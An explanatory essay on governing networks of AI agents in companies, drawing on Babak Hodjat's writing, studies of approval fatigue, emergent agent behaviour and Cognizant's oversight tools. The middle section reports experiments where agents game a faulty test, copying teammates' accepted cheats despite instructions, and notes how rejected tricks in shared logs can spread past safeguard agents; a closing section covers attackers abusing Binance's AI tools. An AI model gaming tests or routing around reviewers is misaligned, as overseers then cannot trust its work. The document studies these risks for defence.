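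Evidence that people approve agents' requests carelessly would support the change, though Hodjat doesn't give this reason. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users to approve each command. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

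An automated AI check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it let through. Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk, so the gap between the check and human reviewers may be smaller in ordinary work. Still, the result is a bad sign for any company that relies on a tired employee to catch what its other safeguards miss.

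Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found similar habits without staging a test. Their paper, *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later part. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the change, but Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly.

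Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

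All these studies concern software developers. A purchasing manager who sees a supplier, a quantity and a price can judge a request more easily than a programmer faced with an obscure command. People also seem to look harder at larger decisions, since Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of individual requests. This supports Hodjat's 2025 wording, which reserved approval for higher-risk behavior, over his sample rule that a person must confirm every purchase. A manager may well read a quarterly toner plan before approving it, but will probably approve the fortieth request for a single cartridge without reading it.

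Watching an agent may not be easier than approving its actions. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, as most managers are. A human on the loop therefore depends on software to flag problems.

### Behavior that nobody designed

A company can check each agent separately and still miss emergent behavior, which is group behavior that nobody designed. Hodjat himself says little about it. His closest remark in the May 2025 podcast was that alignment "kind of breaks down" when an agent deals with agents that represent other businesses. The topics listed for his AI-Curious interview include redundancy and safety thresholds but not emergent behavior.

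Hodjat co-authored *TerraLingua* (2026), which introduces a simulated world where LLM agents gather food, reproduce, die and leave written messages for later agents. His lab, Cognizant AI Lab, describes one run in which a message began as "Caution: Unknown dangers may be present." Agents kept rewriting it until it read "URGENT: ALL FOOD AREAS ARE FATAL", and the population starved even though there was plenty of food. In another run, rival factions spent about 70 time steps on manifestos and ate little.

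These agents had no assigned task, and the lab picked its most striking runs for an article promoting the simulator as a place to test business agents. A mass panic is unlikely among business agents, but they also read and build on one another's records, so a false note that a supplier is blocked could spread in much the same way. When HFS Research asked leaders at 108 large companies about unforeseen challenges with agents, 22% mentioned emergent or unpredictable behavior, such as agents writing their own policies or rushing customer service calls. That figure is only a rough guide, because the question was optional and open-ended and HFS has worked with Cognizant on this subject.

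### Cheating among 20,000 agents

The strongest evidence comes from outside Cognizant. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether agents copy one another's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't complete the task was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. Agents cheated by making the faulty test pass anyway, for example with code that returned the required wrong answer.

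Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted or rejected it. The following results come from several of the experiments:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
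| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabeled cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and no acceptance labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When honest agents gave warnings, they kept that share at 12%.

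The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round it worked, and about 16,000 of them used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another team found an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so choosing a particular company's model is not a dependable safeguard. The task also pushed agents toward cheating, because no honest solution could pass.

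Something similar may have happened outside such experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents using exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. It is unclear how much the suggestions influenced them, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

These results show how weak a rule in a prompt can be. Every agent was instructed not to cheat, but one accepted example was often enough to override the rule. The results also reveal a problem with safeguard agents. For example, a purchasing agent might split an order to stay under its spending limit, and the safeguard agent might reject it. If the rejected order stays in a log that other agents read, they learn the trick from it. The safeguard agent could miss any of their new attempts, and once one succeeds,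 the trick spreads much faster than it did after the rejections.

### What a checker can still do

One good reply, which Hodjat has not made himself, is that rejection can still prevent harm even though it gave little protection against imitation. Blocking a purchase stops it, however many agents have learned the trick. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, 59 cheated themselves, but if their work had gone to the same reviewer, at the same error rate, it would probably have rejected all 59.

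This defense depends on the reviewer's accuracy, and a padded invoice may be harder to spot than code written to satisfy one faulty test. The reviewer also used the same model as the agents it judged. A company would do better with a checker that runs on a different model, has its own access to contracts and prices, and doesn't see which earlier orders went through. Vaid similarly recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests. The equivalent for purchases is to compare the order with the delivery and the invoice, using records that the purchasing agent can't see or change.

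Rules in code are stronger still. A payment system with a fixed monthly limit doesn't imitate anyone, so it will block every order that exceeds the limit, no matter how many came before.

Some evidence also supports Hodjat's advice to reset an agent's context. Among agents that moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. The logs that Hodjat wants for auditing should therefore go to the people and programs that check the agents, while the working agents see only what they need for the next order. Vaid has not yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading.

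## Who answers for what agents do, and how should a company govern them?

No checker catches everything, so somebody has to answer for the bad orders and messages that get through. In his World Economic Forum article, Hodjat argues that this must be a person, in three steps:

1. Interconnected agents will become the "fabric" of organizations.
2. Humans will remain "the sole bearers of responsibility" for the foreseeable future, unless culture and society change profoundly.
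3. Humans must therefore have the last word on higher-risk behavior.

The second step roughly describes current law, except that the responsible party is often a company. Srinivasan (2026), on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's site, cites California's AB 316 for the principle that people can't disclaim responsibility because an AI system acted autonomously. Korean privacy law requires a company to supervise an outside AI supplier that handles personal data for it. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) explains in a column for the news site iNews24 that a contract in which the supplier accepts responsibility doesn't remove the company's own duties.

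The conclusion needs another premise, which Hodjat leaves out. A restaurant owner answers for food poisoning without tasting every dish, because the owner controls the hiring, kitchen rules and inspections. A company could likewise answer for its agents by designing, testing and monitoring them well, without anyone approving each action. Responsibility alone therefore doesn't require approval in advance. Such approval matters most when the harm would be too large or too permanent to repair afterwards, which is a good reason to limit it to higher-risk behavior, as Hodjat does.

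### Which human?

Suppose an employee types "I'm off from Friday and back in March" into the company intranet. The HR agent misses "back in March" and records a resignation. The payroll agent then stops the salary, the IT agent closes the employee's account and the benefits agent ends the health insurance. These three agents respond correctly to a resignation, and each step looks too routine to need approval.

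The HR manager could answer for this, since the HR agent made the mistake. So could the payroll manager, whose agent stopped a salary without checking, or the chief information officer (CIO), who let the agents connect. Hodjat doesn't say which of them should. In 1998 he and Amamiya put the responsibility on the designers, but that was simpler when one small team designed the whole network. Under AAOSA, each department's agent determines which messages concern it, so perhaps nobody understands the whole chain.

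Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The Accountability Vacuum*, call this distributed causation, meaning that no single actor controlled every link. They add that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. Srinivasan lists several ways for legislators to divide liability in the harder case where the agents come from different developers. With joint and several liability, the injured person could recover the full amount from any of the developers. With proportional fault, each would pay a share. The law could also presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible unless that developer can show otherwise.

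A company could adapt the last option for its own departments, because it identifies who is responsible before anything goes wrong. But every AAOSA agent orchestrates the agents below it, so "the orchestrating agent" could mean several of them. It would be clearer to make one person responsible for a whole process, such as employee departures. That person could require someone in HR to confirm each resignation before any other agent receives it. That one check would have prevented all three later errors.

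### Which cases reach a person

In *To manage AI agents, start by demystifying them*, Hodjat uses customer support to show how people and agents could divide the work. A triage agent classifies each issue. A resolution agent, trained on a troubleshooting knowledge base, handles what it can, and a handoff agent flags complex or sensitive issues for human representatives. Agents handle tasks that are high-volume or need split-second decisions, such as looking up a disputed bill, while people handle ambiguous, relational or financially sensitive ones, such as a complaint that threatens legal action.

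The division is sensible, but an agent decides which cases reach a person, and people can have the final say only on those. A customer who politely mentions "my solicitor" may never get past the resolution agent. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 monthly issues are sensitive and the handoff agent catches 95% of them, missing 100. If staff check a random sample of the issues it didn't flag, only about one in a thousand will be a sensitive issue that it missed.

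A rule in code could send every refund above a fixed amount to a person, whatever the handoff agent concludes. For ambiguous cases, the company could let customers ask for a person directly, an option Hodjat's example doesn't include.

### Letting employees build agents

Hodjat wants people throughout a business, not just one department, to experiment with building agents after training in the company's rules for responsible AI. An agent that an employee builds or buys must pass a vetting process before it joins the network or other employees can find it. The CIO starts defining that process, with help from the legal and human resources departments. Staff test the agent alone and then in a sandboxed version of the larger system. If it behaves erratically once it is live, they remove it. Hodjat also thinks employees should help decide which tasks they keep.

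Cognizant learned why the vetting matters when its teams built agents independently, before it unified its intranet. In its notes to a June podcast, Cognizant (2026) acknowledges that "governance risk was growing" at the time.

Hodjat doesn't include the security department in his list of vetters, but Lee would involve it from the start, alongside legal. One round of vetting is not enough, because the harm an agent can cause depends on which other agents it is connected to. A triage agent that only sorts messages is fairly harmless until somebody connects it to a new agent that pays refunds. The company should then test the triage agent again, even though nobody has changed it. A network of 200 agents has 19,900 possible pairs, so testers have to concentrate on the connections the network allows.

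The decision logs Hodjat recommends would help after a failure. In the resignation example, a useful log would contain the employee's original message, the text the HR agent passed on, and the versions of the model and prompt it used. The agent's explanation would be a poor substitute because an LLM can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its output.

### What TRUST does

Cognizant uses the name TRUST for two different things. Its *Maintaining the highest standards of integrity* presents the TRUST Framework as "a practical model" for applying the company's responsible AI principles, one of which commits Cognizant to appropriate human oversight and to taking responsibility for the results of its AI. In his Tahawultech.com interview, however, Hodjat calls TRUST "itself a multi-agent system". That description better fits Neuro AI Trust, a software platform that the company launched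 in July 2026 and, according to Cognizant's *Neuro AI Trust*, built on the framework. Amir Banifatemi, Cognizant's chief responsible AI officer, leads its strategy and governance in this area, according to the World Economic Forum's *Amir Banifatemi*.

Cognizant (2026) says in its launch announcement that the platform's "guardian agents" watch for problems that develop over many messages, such as two agents that keep disputing the same request. These agents resemble Hodjat's safeguard agents. The platform also checks each interaction against the client's policies, then allows it, issues a warning or blocks it. It can pause a risky or unclear decision until a person approves it, rejects it or asks for more information. Auditors can replay an interaction and see which policy applied. Legal and risk staff can change a policy without waiting for new software, so a badly written policy can also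 take effect immediately.

No independent evaluation of the framework or the platform appears to be public. Banifatemi says the company knows the platform is effective "because we have applied it to our own AI systems", but gives no results. The announcement quotes an analyst at the research firm IDC on what buyers want, and cites a Gartner finding that organizations with AI governance platforms are 3.4 times more likely to govern AI effectively. That finding covers such platforms in general, and may reflect that well-run organizations are more likely to buy them. A better test would be to plant known faults in a client's network, then measure how many the guardian agents catch and how much legitimate work they block.

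### The intranet figures

The platform runs on Cognizant's intranet, 1Cognizant, and this deployment is the company's main evidence that large agent networks work. Hodjat told Tahawultech.com that the system, launched in mid-2025, had reduced incident tickets by 45% across 11 million inquiries. Cognizant's *Q&A* (2026) reports that tickets halved in five months, with more than 10 million agent interactions and 92% positive feedback. The two figures for the drop in tickets may cover different periods, and neither source explains how the company counted.

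The same *Q&A* gives an average of 10,000 daily users, under 3% of the company's employees. Cognizant attributes the fall in tickets to employees who used to file them when they couldn't find something, which is plausible. But an employee who gets a wrong answer about leave may also file no ticket, and may even give positive feedback. To judge the agents' accuracy, Cognizant would need to check a sample of answers against company records and publish the error rate.

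### How far agents resemble a workforce

Hodjat encourages managers to think of agents as they would new hires, who also need a role, instructions, training, monitoring and access to data. He writes that "like any workforce, these systems are governable," because a company can remove a faulty agent from the process.

In some ways agents are easier to manage than people. A company can test an agent by giving it the same difficult complaint 500 times, then change one sentence of its instructions and repeat the test, which would be impractical with an employee. The company can also restore yesterday's version of an agent, or run a hundred copies during a busy week.

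The copies also weaken the comparison. If a payroll clerk keeps misreading a tax form, a replacement will probably read it correctly. But when an agent misreads the form, a second agent with the same model and instructions probably will too, and so may the agent that supervises both. An agent that makes the same mistake every time doesn't look erratic, so people may not think to remove it. Hodjat writes that staff can take an agent out "without disturbing the system as a whole", but if it was the only payroll agent, payroll questions go unanswered until somebody replaces it.

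Punishment also can't deter agents the way it deters employees. An employee who pads invoices risks dismissal, a lawsuit and perhaps prison, and colleagues notice when somebody is caught. An agent has no salary or savings to lose, and switching it off prevents its next mistake but gives other agents no reason to behave better. Any deterrent has to act on the people and companies who build and use agents, which supports Hodjat's view that responsibility stays with humans.

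The law also treats AI agents and employees differently. Under vicarious liability, employers answer for many of their employees' wrongs, even when the employer did nothing wrong. The law firm Clifford Chance points out that this doctrine fails "by definition" without a human agent. A person harmed by an AI agent may therefore need another basis for a claim, such as showing that the company was careless in testing it. Some people propose making the AI system a legal person that could owe damages. This would be the kind of profound change that Hodjat allows for, but Clifford Chance warns that it could let the humans behind the system escape responsibility.

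### Other companies' agents

Inside a company, managers know whose agents they are dealing with. Hodjat expects this to change with what he calls the Agentic Web, an internet where semi-autonomous agents negotiate and transact for people and organizations. He writes in his World Economic Forum article that teams of agents may meet with "varying levels of trust and even adversity", and he told Tahawultech.com that there is "an immediate need for trust protocols".

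Suppose a supplier's agent messages a company's purchasing agent to say the supplier has a new bank account. The purchasing agent needs to check whether the message comes from the supplier, whether the sender is allowed to change payment details and whether the new account is genuine. Protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent already let agents from different organizations find and contact each other. But King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026), in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, write that companies still lack a common baseline for verifying agents' identities and credentials. Fayad (2026), in *Approaches to Agentic AI Identity Management*, finds no standard that covers the whole chain from a user's assistant to a supplier's agent.

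In *Cognizant CAIO Babak Hodjat explains how Agentic AI will transform enterprises*, Singh reports Hodjat as saying that Cognizant is working on such standards with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. In July 2026 the ITU (2026) announced a group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. The group's terms of reference exclude agent protocols and AI governance, so other groups will have to write the protocols that Hodjat wants. Even a good identity standard would solve only part of the bank account problem. Lee observes that a company also has to check that an authenticated user or agent is doing permitted work, since an attacker may have taken over a genuine account.

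### Keeping private data out of the conversation

Cognizant's Neuro SAN framework addresses a narrower danger, that agents will repeat private data to an LLM or to another company's agents. It carries this data in a channel called "sly_data", separate from the agents' text. The framework gives the data only to "coded tools", the ordinary programs that agents call, and never adds it to the text that an LLM processes.

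Cognizant illustrates this with a secure database of personal records. The user's ID arrives in the private channel. One coded tool uses it to obtain a temporary key, which it puts in the channel. A second tool uses the key to retrieve the record and puts that in the channel too. The agents exchange messages about which record they need without receiving the ID, the key or the record. An "allow" block in the configuration file then lists what may leave the network, so the developer can return the record to the user without the key. Similar lists control what passes to and from other agent networks.

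The design is strong because code enforces all of this, but it has gaps. The LLM reads a user's request and extracts the details before the system stores them in the private channel, as Cognizant (2026) explains in an article about an airport system. If an employee types a social security number into the chat, the model therefore processes it before it reaches the private channel. A careless developer can also write a tool that returns private data as ordinary text, and Cognizant acknowledges that privacy remains the developer's job.

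Data in the channel also stays out of the logs. That protects employees, but an auditor may then be unable to tell whose record an agent opened unless the tool keeps its own protected log. Hiding a key from an agent also doesn't stop the agent from asking a tool to use the key for something harmful.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using the company's own AI tools. Hodjat does not appear to have commented on the theft, but it is a useful test of his advice.

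Landymore (2026) reports in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* that the attack began in June, when an engineer looking for an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and installed tampered software. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets. In September a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to download a coding assignment that contained malicious code.

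According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the attackers used that engineer's computer and Binance's internal AI tools on October 20 to reach the devices of two wallet engineers. On one device they found a token, a digital credential that let them deploy software on the company's systems. Nine days later they moved 233 million units of the currency XRP out of five wallets in about four minutes.

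The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the AI tools were the only new part of the hack. The other steps relied on familiar methods and weaknesses, including an overly broad deployment permission, and "none of it required a model".

Public accounts don't explain exactly what the AI tools did, so it is hard to say whether better vetting would have helped. A tool can pass every test and still serve an attacker who controls an employee's computer, because the requests come from a genuine account. A channel like sly_data would probably not have protected the token, because the attackers found it on an engineer's device. Logs might have helped if somebody had reviewed them during the nine days before the transfers. A narrower permission would have limited what the attackers could do with the token even if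 nobody had noticed them. Binance has since rebuilt its AI tools and said it will cover the loss itself.
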